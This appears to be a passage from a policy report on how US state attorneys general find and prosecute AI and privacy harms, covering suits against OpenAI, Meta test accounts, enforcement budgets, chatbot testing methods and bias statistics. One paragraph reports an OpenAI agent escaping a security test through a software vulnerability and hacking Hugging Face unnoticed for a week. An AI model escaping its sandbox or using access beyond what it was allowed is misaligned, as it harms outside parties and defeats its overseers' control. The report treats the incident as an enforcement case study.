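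An attorney general's office that also handles criminal cases can find evidence involving AI in a suspect's files, without relying on a private plaintiff. Florida state prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and the Florida Attorney General says that this review led to a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Such evidence turns up only after a harm serious enough for the police to investigate.

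On 14 October 2026, the day of the Character.AI notice, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article in the newsletter Platformer, dozens of private suits had come first, and all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. All eight states claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while knowing of serious risks. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

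Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, makes the most specific allegation about how ChatGPT treats teenagers. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that Arizona accuses the chatbot of prompting teenagers to reveal private details and of sometimes discouraging them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities the same things. The allegation could have come from staff posing as teenagers, a family's chat logs or published research, but the coverage of the suit does not make clear which.

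For other allegations the origin is clearer.

**Private lawsuits.** Iowa's petition cites suits by parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). It also cites parents whose teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that they say the chatbot told him was safe.

Attorneys general draw on research and the press. Nebraska's announcement of its suit, carried by the local station KVSH in *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), refers to a "growing body of research" on delusions, medical advice and harm to critical thinking. Florida's complaint also draws on studies, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). When Attorney General Brenna Bird announced Iowa's suit, she quoted a Politico interview in which Altman said the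 world should accept some bad things in exchange for the technology's benefits.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. States that allege deception need the company's own assurances, which are public. Florida's complaint, for instance, begins by disputing OpenAI's web page on parental controls (Florida Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI has also published accounts of its models' misbehaviour, and some of the states now rely on such incidents.

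The most serious of these incidents came in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), 15 states demanded an explanation on 3 August. In their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), the states wrote that the agent had escaped through a software vulnerability and that OpenAI had not confirmed that the test environment was isolated. They cited a 24 July Reuters report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI did not notice the hack for a week.

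This case is weak evidence that attorneys general can detect a failure inside a laboratory. They wrote to OpenAI within weeks, and some of them sued within three months, but the agent had attacked another company and the incident was already in the news when they wrote. If the agent had broken the same rules without leaving OpenAI's own network, there would have been no outside victim and perhaps no news report to alert the states. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, by Stan (2026), describes a remedy that would partly close this gap by letting outside monitors see what the attorney general currently cannot. Besides fines of $10,000 per violation, Arkansas wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until those monitors confirm that the safeguards work.

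**The states' own demands.** By June 2026, New York had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation by several states. The subpoena sought records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026), and OpenAI said it was cooperating. New York is not among the eight states that made allegations in October, and nothing public links those allegations to documents from the subpoena. Iowa had its own investigation, and Blankinship, the state's chief deputy attorney general, asked permission to hire a private law firm for it. Some of Iowa's facts may come from that investigation.

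None of the announcements or news reports describes any of the eight states running its own test of ChatGPT. The complaints are long (Arkansas's is 73 pages) and may well include such tests, but offices usually publicize their undercover work, so I would guess that tests played a small part.

States can properly build a case on public facts, just as a prosecutor does not have to discover the crime. A lawsuit also gives them access to internal documents that journalists and grieving parents may never have seen. But the eight suits added little to the detection of harm when they were filed. They came almost 14 months after the Raine family's suit, close to the delay between Garcia's suit and Kentucky's.

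OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls, break reminders and a stricter version of the model for minors. ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. The company told the Associated Press that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. OpenAI said of the agents that it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. It would prefer industry-wide rules to lawsuits against one company.

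An average of 15 minutes is compatible with a few teenagers spending many hours, and the states are worried about those teenagers. OpenAI has a better argument on timing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), a longer Associated Press report, notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is safer. The evidence on that point again comes from a third party. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews children's media, reported in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended. No court had ruled on the states' claims when they filed them.

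### New Mexico's test accounts

New Mexico's case against Meta is the best counterexample to this pattern. Before Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued in December 2023, investigators in his office set up Facebook and Instagram accounts in the names of invented children aged 14 or younger. They recorded Meta's systems recommending sexual material to the accounts even when the supposed child had shown no interest in it. Dozens of adults contacted the accounts, some asking for explicit pictures. The account of one invented 13-year-old attracted thousands of followers, most of them men.

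The method answers the usual objection that public enforcers wait for somebody else to find the harm. It also gave the state evidence that did not depend on a victim's memory or a family's willingness to make a child's messages public. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection statute and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The statute allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal. Platformer's article on the eight states reports that winnings from Meta under the same "consumer protection playbook" had reached $942 million by October, so more money seems to have followed, in New Mexico or elsewhere.

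The office also had earlier reporting to work from. New Mexico's complaint cites a long investigation of child trafficking on Meta's platforms that *The Guardian* published in April 2023. The jury also saw internal company documents and heard from former employees. What a product's maker knew matters a great deal in a deception case, and test accounts can only show what the product does to a user.

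Chatbots should be easier to test than social networks, because the tester needs no other users. In September 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, had adults pose as children on Character.AI. In 50 hours of conversation they logged 669 harmful exchanges, or about one every four and a half minutes. Fifty hours is little more than a week's work for one person, so almost any attorney general could have run the same test a year earlier, before Garcia sued. It is more likely that nobody in those offices had thought to look than that they lacked the staff.

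A company can object that testers steered its chatbot towards bad answers, so an attorney general's office needs to keep its prompts on file. The same question can also produce different replies, so the office needs many conversations to show how often a fault occurs. To test for discrimination, it can submit pairs of applications that differ only in age or race, but only where outsiders can reach the system and see its decisions. No test of a released product would have revealed the escape of OpenAI's agent, which happened during the company's own research.

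The table lists the earliest source on public record for ten of the matters above. The sample is not random and favours well-known cases with a documented origin, so its proportions can't be generalised to enforcement as a whole. Although the cases were chosen to cover every channel, none began with a harm that could be detected only by comparing many people's outcomes.

| Case | First known source | Who could see the harm |
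| --- | --- | --- |
| Tractor Supply | Customer complaint | The customer |
| Blackbaud | Company's breach notice | The company |
| Sling TV | Sweep | Any user who tried to opt out |
| General Motors | Newspaper report | The company and its data buyers |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Leaked document in the press | Users saw the chats, only insiders the rules |
| Instagram's effect on teenagers | Whistleblower | The company's researchers |
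| Character.AI | Private lawsuit | The family |
| OpenAI: harm to teenagers | Private lawsuits | The families |
| OpenAI: escaped agent | Press and OpenAI's own account | OpenAI and the hacked company |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Press, then the state's test accounts | Young users |

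## What money, staff and technical skill do the offices have?

Many attorneys general have no separate budget for privacy or technology. Fishel and Shephard (2024), two lawyers at a firm that defends companies, say tight state budgets have led offices to give this work to existing consumer protection or computer crime divisions. Texas is an exception. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) found that the Texas attorney general's 2024 budget included more than $5 million to enforce the state's new privacy act. Just over $1 million was for salaries and nearly $4 million was for professional services, apparently mostly to build a "consumer data privacy system".

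These figures almost certainly cover fiscal 2024, which ran from September 2023 to August 2024. The Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 88th Legislative Regular Session* (2023), an official estimate of the privacy bill's cost, puts that year's cost at $5.58 million, including $3.56 million in one-time costs, chiefly for the same system. The estimate falls to $1.96 million in fiscal 2025 and $1.71 million a year after that. The IAPP reports that the budget recommended keeping the higher level until at least 2027, so the office may have received more than the estimate. But the staff were expected to cost only about $1.5 million a year. The plan was for 12 people: five lawyers, two legal assistants, a compliance analyst, two data analysts, a programmer and a systems administrator. Ken Paxton launched the team in June 2024 and called it the largest of its kind in the country.

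The IAPP's early 2025 article also has figures for several other states. For California, the table adds the attorney general's 2019 plans, from San Francisco Public Press' *California attorney general plans few privacy law enforcements* (2019), and the budget of the state's separate privacy agency, from *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2026).

| Office | Period | Budget | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
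| Texas attorney general, privacy act | Fiscal 2024 | $5.6 million (estimate) | 12 |
| Colorado attorney general, all consumer protection and antitrust | 2024 | Under $6.7 million | About 45 |
| Maryland attorney general, all consumer protection | 2024 | $12.5 million | Not given |
| California attorney general, privacy | 2019 (proposed) | $4.7 million | 23 |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | 2025–26 | $15.9 million | 53 |
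| A handful of states whose privacy acts began in 2025 | Early 2025 | Not given | Two lawyers and a technologist each |
| Utah and Virginia | Early 2025 | Not given | One lawyer each |

A larger general consumer protection budget doesn't necessarily lead to more privacy cases. Maryland's consumer protection section has nearly twice the budget of Colorado's, yet Maryland took no privacy action of its own from 2020 to 2024, while Colorado took eight. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, asked legislators for a tax on data brokers to pay for specialists. Without specialists, he said, his office "simply cannot effectively regulate this evolving industry".

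Announcements of new units are a poor guide to capacity. Fishel and Shephard list Virginia among the states that created a dedicated privacy unit in 2024, but the IAPP lists it among those with a single full-time privacy lawyer. New Hampshire announced a unit in August 2024, a few months before its privacy act took effect. If the unit follows the staffing pattern of other states with new acts, it has about three people. A unit can also have a narrow purpose. Florida's newest one investigates companies with ties to China and other foreign adversaries (Duball, 2026, *State of the states*).

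New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of that act, help enforce state laws on chatbots and AI-generated intimate images, and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. The article mentions no headcount or budget. James (2026), in *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, places the unit in the Economic Justice Division and says Cristy Phillips, formerly the division's special counsel, will run it. What the unit can do about frontier models will depend mostly on how many engineers Phillips can hire.

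### Posts for enforcing AI laws

Texas and Colorado each gave the attorney general sole power to enforce a broad AI law, but their official cost estimates differ widely. The Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) records that the attorney general's office wanted 12 more posts, at $1.27 million a year in salaries: four lawyers, two legal assistants, an investigator, a compliance analyst, two data analysts, a programmer and a systems administrator. An earlier estimate, for the bill as introduced, included 15 posts.

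None of these jobs is in machine learning. The office planned to spend $4 million a year, more than three times the salary bill, on outside experts "such as machine learning engineers" to help investigate cases and testify. In the first year only, it would spend another $4.1 million on a complaint portal, automated notices, case management and equipment. With some project management, the office's costs come to about $9.7 million in fiscal 2026 and $5.5 million in 2027, before benefits and overheads.

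The bill appropriated no money, and this was only an estimate of need. It came from the office that would receive the funding, which had a strong incentive to ask for a lot. Still, the estimate is the most detailed public account of what an attorney general thinks AI enforcement requires.

None of the $46,190 for Colorado's new AI law will pay for enforcement. Armstrong and Vivek (2026), in *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, allotted the whole sum to a part-time lawyer who would write the rules, and put the following year's cost at zero. They expected the attorney general's office to handle AI complaints alongside other deceptive trade practice complaints, within existing resources. In estimating the law's effect on the courts, they assumed that companies would obey it and that few new cases would follow. That may turn out to be true, but it takes for granted that companies will be deterred from breaking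 the law, which is what enforcement is supposed to achieve.

Colorado's 2024 law came with no new money for any agency either. Armstrong and Vivek explain that the analysts at the time assumed the law did not apply to the state's own computer systems. Yet in *SB 24-205* (2024), Colorado Legislative Council Staff assumed the attorney general would handle most of the cases.

### California's request for private lawsuits

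In 2018 and 2019, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, took the unusual step of telling the legislature that his office could not enforce a major law alone and asking it to let the public sue. The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018, allowed private suits only over data breaches. Becerra objected in a letter to its sponsors in August 2018. According to a summary by Hunton (2018), he complained mainly of burdens on his office, such as a duty to give legal opinions to any business that asked. Legislators were considering $700,000 and five posts to help him write the rules.

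In February 2019 Becerra and Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson announced SB 561, a bill that would have let people sue over any violation of the act and removed the cure period, the 30 days companies had to fix a violation before the attorney general could sue (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Becerra, Senator Jackson Introduce Legislation*, 2019). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 561 (Jackson)* (2019) quotes his reasons. He called private suits a "critical adjunct to governmental enforcement" and said his office would need far more money without them. He also warned that some companies would break the law deliberately, given the "low probability that their particular violation will immediately be detected", and fix the problem only after a notice. He was telling legislators that *p* was low and that the cure period reduced *F* to nothing.

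Stacey Schesser, who supervised the privacy lawyers, told a Senate hearing in April that she expected to prosecute only three cases a year even with 23 staff and $4.7 million, San Francisco Public Press reported. She based this on the hours her office had spent on similar cases. Her estimate works out to nearly eight people and $1.6 million per case. At that rate, a small state's team of two lawyers and a technologist would finish one case every two and a half years.

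Schesser also pointed out that Ireland, with an eighth of California's population, had 140 people enforcing Europe's privacy law. The comparison is a little unfair because Ireland supervises many American technology companies for the whole European Union.

The California Chamber of Commerce replied that enforcement by a regulator had been the central bargain behind the act. Its advocate, Sarah Boot, said the bill would let "thousands of trial attorneys" test whether businesses had complied perfectly. An advertising technology executive who also opposed the bill thought private suits could bankrupt companies regardless of merit. The bill still let companies cure a violation before a private plaintiff sued. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 16 May, which stopped it for the year, according to Akin Gump's *Proposed Bill to Expand the CCPA's Private Right of Action Likely Dead*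 (2019).

Schesser's forecast supported her office's own bill, so it may have been self-serving, and it proved too optimistic judged by the number of settlements. Enforcement began in July 2020, but the first settlement, $1.2 million from the cosmetics retailer Sephora, came in August 2022, and Fishel and Shephard counted only four by October 2024. The office's enforcement went beyond these settlements, because many companies complied after receiving a notice and never faced a public case.

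Much of what Becerra wanted has since happened by other routes. In November 2020 voters created a second enforcer, the California Privacy Protection Agency. It has 53 posts, slightly more than the 50 or so in the privacy division of the Federal Trade Commission, long the main American privacy enforcer. But the agency also writes rules and runs a register of data brokers. The IAPP put its enforcement staff at about a dozen lawyers and technologists in early 2025, and Chitambira reports a proposal to add six posts from July 2026, at $1.6 million. The agency has also added an auditing function, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Leader's Goal* (2026). Since January 2023 the attorney general has been free to refuse companies time to fix violations. Californians still lack the wider right to sue that SB 561 would have given them.

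The attorney general's funding has changed too. Penalties under the act used to go into a state fund meant mainly for enforcement, but as of March 2025 the legislature had never released any of it to the enforcers, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2025). The governor proposed giving the attorney general $350,000 a year from the fund. Penalties the office wins now go into an account that only it can spend, and only on privacy enforcement, according to a California Legislature analysis of a later bill. This lets an effective office hire more staff, but it also strengthens the temptation Lemos and Minzner described to pursue cases for the money.

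California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is building his office's capacity to deal with AI, although the legislature has not required it. A bill to make the office hire or train legal and technical staff on AI stalled in committee in August 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 69*, 2025). By November, Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026, he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme while investigating xAI over sexualised images (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

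### What technologists check now

A lot of privacy enforcement needs no technologist. Oregon's staff work from companies' privacy notices, and Connecticut has reviewed such notices in five sweeps. Checking whether a company follows its notice is harder.

Compliance with opt-out signals is one of the simpler things to check. A tester can load a site with Global Privacy Control switched off in the browser, record which cookies the site sets and which advertising companies receive data, then repeat the visit with the signal on. If nothing changes, the site is probably ignoring the signal. In August 2025, Connecticut, California and Colorado sent letters to businesses that appeared to be ignoring it. But the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General interprets the law as covering all personal data, including data shared without cookies. A company could therefore pass the browser test and still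 sell its customer list, and an investigator would need the company's records to find out.

Phone apps take more work to test. A tester can install an app on a test phone and route its traffic through a computer that records what the app sends and to whom. Connecticut tested a fertility tracker this way, on iOS and Android, to see where users' data went. It also tested a popular game provider's apps and found software development kits (code from other companies) of a kind often used for targeted advertising. The kits' presence doesn't prove that the provider used children's data for advertising, because that function can be switched off. The investigation was still open when the office reported it.

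Connecticut was the first state to set up a separate privacy section. A report from its attorney general's office credits "a robust team of experts and technologists" but doesn't give the team's size. Despite having this team, the office relied mostly on information requests in its work on minors' privacy, because the problems were complex and rarely visible on the surface. The report mentions an investigation of a chatbot company but doesn't describe any test of the chatbot.

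### Testing an AI system, step by step

A privacy test usually checks whether an app sent certain data to a certain company, and one recording can show that. Investigating an AI system takes more steps because the system may behave well a thousand times before it behaves badly.

1. Get access to the system. Anyone can open a chatbot account, so an office can do this itself. A hiring tool is normally available only to employers, and the office needs a willing customer or a civil investigative demand. It should also require the company to preserve the version that was in use at the time of the harm, since a newer model may behave differently.
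2. Write test cases, and decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Lawyers can do much of this, because the standard comes from the law or from the company's own promises. For a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers, they would also need a psychologist.
3. Run the cases many times and save every exchange. One programmer can automate this for a public chatbot.
4. Obtain logs of real use. Tests show what a system can do, while logs show what it did to residents. Only the company has them, and an office needs data analysts and secure storage to handle thousands of private conversations.
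5. Examine the training data, the company's internal tests and its design decisions. These may explain why the fault occurred and whether anyone at the company knew. Few offices have staff who could do this without help from machine learning engineers.
6. Calculate how often the fault occurs and how uncertain that figure is. A data analyst can do this for a simple failure rate, but comparisons between groups of people are harder and usually call for an expert witness.

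A clean result from a small test is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe, because rare failures take many tests to find. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations about self-harm. An investigator who tries 100 conversations has only a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure. To have a 95 percent chance, she needs about 30,000 conversations, which is far more than a person could type but easy for a script. If 300 independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

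An office with a programmer and a data analyst could therefore do the first three steps for any public chatbot, and part of the sixth. Texas requested both positions for its AI act. A team with one capable technologist could do a simpler version. For a hiring model, the same office depends on the company from the start, and it needs a reason to pick that company before it can send a demand.

### Hired experts and private law firms

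Texas's plan to buy AI expertise makes sense for the last steps. Few cases need a machine learning engineer all year, and the one programmer in the attorney general's plan would earn $137,066, far less than a leading AI company would offer. The Texas estimate also gives a rough price for examining an AI system. The Department of Information Resources, a separate agency, expected to spend $50,000 to $400,000 per system in a programme that lets companies try out AI under state supervision. At those prices, $4 million would cover 10 to 80 systems a year. Investigations would probably cost more because companies in the programme, unlike defendants, take part voluntarily.

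Hired experts are seriously limited, though, because an office hires them for a case, after somebody has already suspected a fault. A permanent technologist can test popular products without waiting for a lead, and can apply lessons from earlier investigations. Outside experts may also have a conflict of interest, because they have worked for AI companies or hope to. New York's plan for one unit to help investigators throughout the office is a reasonable compromise, and small states can borrow specialists from larger ones in joint cases.

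An attorney general can also hire a private law firm and pay it a share of what the state recovers, known as a contingency fee. States did this in the tobacco cases of the 1990s, and Texas used private firms in its biometric privacy case against Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion. Iowa's request to hire a firm for its OpenAI investigation shows that states are turning to private firms in AI cases too, whether or not they pay a contingency fee. A team of three needs such help to fight a company with hundreds of lawyers. The firm brings lawyers who know the industry, it can pay the experts in advance, and the state loses little if the case fails.

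The usual complaint about hiring outside firms is their fees. Arbitrators awarded $3.3 billion to the private lawyers who represented Texas in its tobacco case. Dan Morales, the attorney general who hired them, later pleaded guilty to a fraud that involved steering tobacco fees to a friend. Eric Lipton reported in 2014 that plaintiffs' firms pitched cases to attorneys general and donated to their campaigns. A firm paid from the money recovered has reason to prefer cash to a change in the company's conduct, even when the change would protect more people.

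Some states have responded by capping outside firms' fees. Florida allows 25 percent of the first $10 million recovered, then smaller shares, down to 5 percent of anything above $25 million, up to a total fee of $50 million. On a recovery of $100 million, the firm would receive $8.5 million. That is much less than a private plaintiff's lawyer would typically expect, but it would pay the staff of Texas's privacy team for more than five years.

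Courts may also require government lawyers to stay in charge. California's Supreme Court held in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010) that public bodies may pay private firms contingency fees in a civil nuisance case if government lawyers control the case, including any settlement. The rule is sensible, but it works only if those lawyers understand the case well enough to overrule the firm. A state with one privacy lawyer may be unable to exercise that control.

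For AI, the bigger problem is which cases a firm working for a share of the recovery would accept. A case over chatbots that harm teenagers across a state could produce a large recovery, but one over a biased screening tool at a few local employers probably would not, and it would cost more to investigate. If the company in a Texas case fixed the violation during its cure period, the firm would have spent its money on experts and earned nothing.

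## Can an attorney general find discrimination that no single victim can see?

Private law firms have little financial reason to challenge a biased screening tool, and complaints are unlikely to reveal one either. If a lender's scoring model approves 60 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent of equally creditworthy applicants from another, each rejected applicant sees only her own result, not the gap between the groups.

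For an applicant in the second group, a rejection is only weak evidence that the lender is biased. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the lender is unbiased and approves 60 percent of people like her, or is biased and approves only 50 percent. An unbiased lender would reject her 40 percent of the time and a biased one 50 percent of the time. A rejection therefore raises the probability of bias from 50 percent to about 56 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.9), which gives her little reason to complain to the attorney general. Someone who gets the loan at an inflated interest rate has even less reason to complain.

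### How many applications an investigator needs

An investigator with access to many applications can do better, but she has to allow for chance, since even a fair lender will approve more of one group than the other in almost any batch. By convention, investigators accept a 5 percent risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap (the power). A standard formula then gives *n*, the number of applications needed from each group:

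*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)) + 0.842 × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) + *b* × (1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the two approval rates, 0.6 and 0.5, and *m* is their average, 0.55. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.842 from the 80 percent power.

*n* = (1.96 × √0.495 + 0.842 × √0.49)² ÷ 0.1² = (1.379 + 0.589)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 387.3

That is about 390 applications from each group. With that many, the investigator would treat any gap above 7 percentage points as unlikely to be chance, and she would detect a true gap of 10 points about 80 percent of the time. With only 50 applications from each group, the threshold would be nearly 20 points, and she would miss a true 10-point gap five times out of six.

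| Approval rates | Applications needed from each group | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 40% | About 100 | 0.67 |
| 60% and 50% | About 390 | 0.83 |
| 60% and 55% | About 1,530 | 0.92 |
| 60% and 58% | About 9,500 | 0.97 |

A national lender receives enough applications for any of these comparisons, but an employer with 200 applicants a year does not. An investigator looking at that employer would have to wait years for enough applications or pool the records of several employers that use the same tool.

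### Why a gap does not prove a violation

American regulators often judge hiring gaps by the four-fifths rule, which uses the ratio in the table's last column. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard. The lender in the example would pass with a ratio of 0.83, but would fail if it approved only 47 percent of the second group.

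A gap can also have an innocent cause. Suppose instead that the two groups are not equally creditworthy, and that the lender approves 70 percent of people with high incomes and 40 percent of people with low incomes, regardless of group. If two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second have high incomes, the overall approval rates are 60 and 50 percent. The gap is real, but the lender treats people with the same income alike.

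Approval rates alone can't settle any part of the usual legal test for disparate impact. The enforcer first has to show that a particular practice causes the gap in approvals between groups. The lender can then defend the practice as a business necessity, for example because income predicts repayment. That explanation may be enough, but the enforcer can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm to the disadvantaged group.

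An office that checks many companies will also get false alarms. If it tests 20 lenders that are all fair, it should expect one to show a statistically significant gap by chance. Such a result is therefore a good reason to demand more documents before announcing anything publicly.

### What Massachusetts found at Earnest

In a rare case of a state acting on this kind of disparity, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the state's version of an assurance of voluntary compliance, contains the terms. Earnest denies the allegations.

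Earnest's models scored each applicant to recommend whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The refinancing model began as a scorecard, with inputs and weights that people at the company chose because they thought they would predict default. Until 13 September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of the average loan default rate at each college. The office alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. The arithmetic is the same as in the income example, with the college's default rate in place of income. But using a college's default rate is harder to justify than using income, because it penalises applicants for other people's defaults.

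Several of the other allegations concern Earnest's underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications. Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. According to the office, underwriters could in practice override the model at their own discretion until 2018, and no written policy explained how to decide on exceptions. Underwriters could, for instance, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases. The office says Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate those decisions. If so, any bias in the decisions carried over to the model, and applicants would have had no way of knowing.

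Applicants may also have received false explanations. Federal law requires a lender to give specific reasons when it rejects someone. Earnest's employees had to pick these reasons from a drop-down menu, and various versions of the menu left out some of the educational factors that the models used. When the true reason was missing, the employee chose another. These reasons are usually the only account of the decision that a rejected applicant sees, so a wrong one makes a useful complaint even less likely.

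Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card. An applicant might have recognised this practice on her own, unlike the others in the case. Finally, the office alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, and it treated that failure as an unfair practice in itself.

It is unclear from the settlement and the announcement what began the inquiry. A complaint about the green card rule or a general review of student lenders could have prompted it. The office might also have gone looking for the Cohort Default Rate, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had warned in 2012 that its use in student lending could disadvantage minority borrowers. An investigator who knew of that warning would have needed only a list of the model's inputs to become suspicious, not 390 applications from each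 group. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) credits two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator. The office may have had statistical help that it did not mention, but the case suggests that a small team can examine an older, simpler model.

But the settlement came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the Cohort Default Rate. Borrowers normally have five years to sue under the federal law on credit discrimination, so time ran out in 2022 for the last people Earnest scored with that input. The settlement does not stop other parties from suing Earnest, but it came too late for that to help these borrowers much. Outsiders also cannot check how large the alleged disparity was, because the settlement does not give approval rates or the number of people affected.

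Earnest must now do most of what the office said it had neglected. It must test its lending models and automatic rejection rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. An internal team with a named head must oversee the testing. Earnest must keep an inventory of each model's algorithms, data, parameters and test results, and store the inputs, prediction and outcome for every application. It may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank. It must also use interpretable models and check that each rejection notice gives the true reasons.

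The company has 180 days to review its compliance, then 90 days to correct any faults and another 60 to report to the office. It must then report annually for three years, and the office can demand the underlying data on Massachusetts customers.

These terms are strong for detection because they create the records an investigator would need next time, but they are weaker as a standard of fairness. The settlement sets no maximum for the gap between groups. Earnest may carry out the review itself and does not have to publish the results, so another state or a rejected applicant would learn nothing from them.

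Other states may find the legal reasoning more useful than the settlement's terms. The office alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate violated the federal credit law and was also unfair under the state's consumer protection statute. The state claim could survive even if federal agencies or courts took a narrower view of disparate impact. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the settlement as state action following reduced federal enforcement.

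### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to make the comparison between groups public. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by race and sex, post a summary online and notify candidates. The law does not forbid biased tools, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds large differences. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,500 a day.

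New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the agency invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. But an applicant would first have to know that the employer used a tool and that the law covered it. Coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output, so two employers with identical software can have different duties.

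In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much an applicant could find out. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checks and a follow-up survey, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

These low figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have sent notices by email or put the report where the students could not find it. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that violate the law, even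 though the law was meant to create transparency.

The reports that employers did post looked suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help a federal investigator or a private plaintiff. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, which is less than a discrimination case can cost.

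Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find by November 2024, 116 in total. In 53 percent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be low. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being checked, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28 percent if these applicants resemble the rest. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so it did not measure how the tool treats anyone.

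### What the state's auditors found

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These included problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and how companies had posted the results.

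The difference is large, and the sample probably makes employers look more compliant than they are. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The review therefore left out any company that used a tool and posted nothing.

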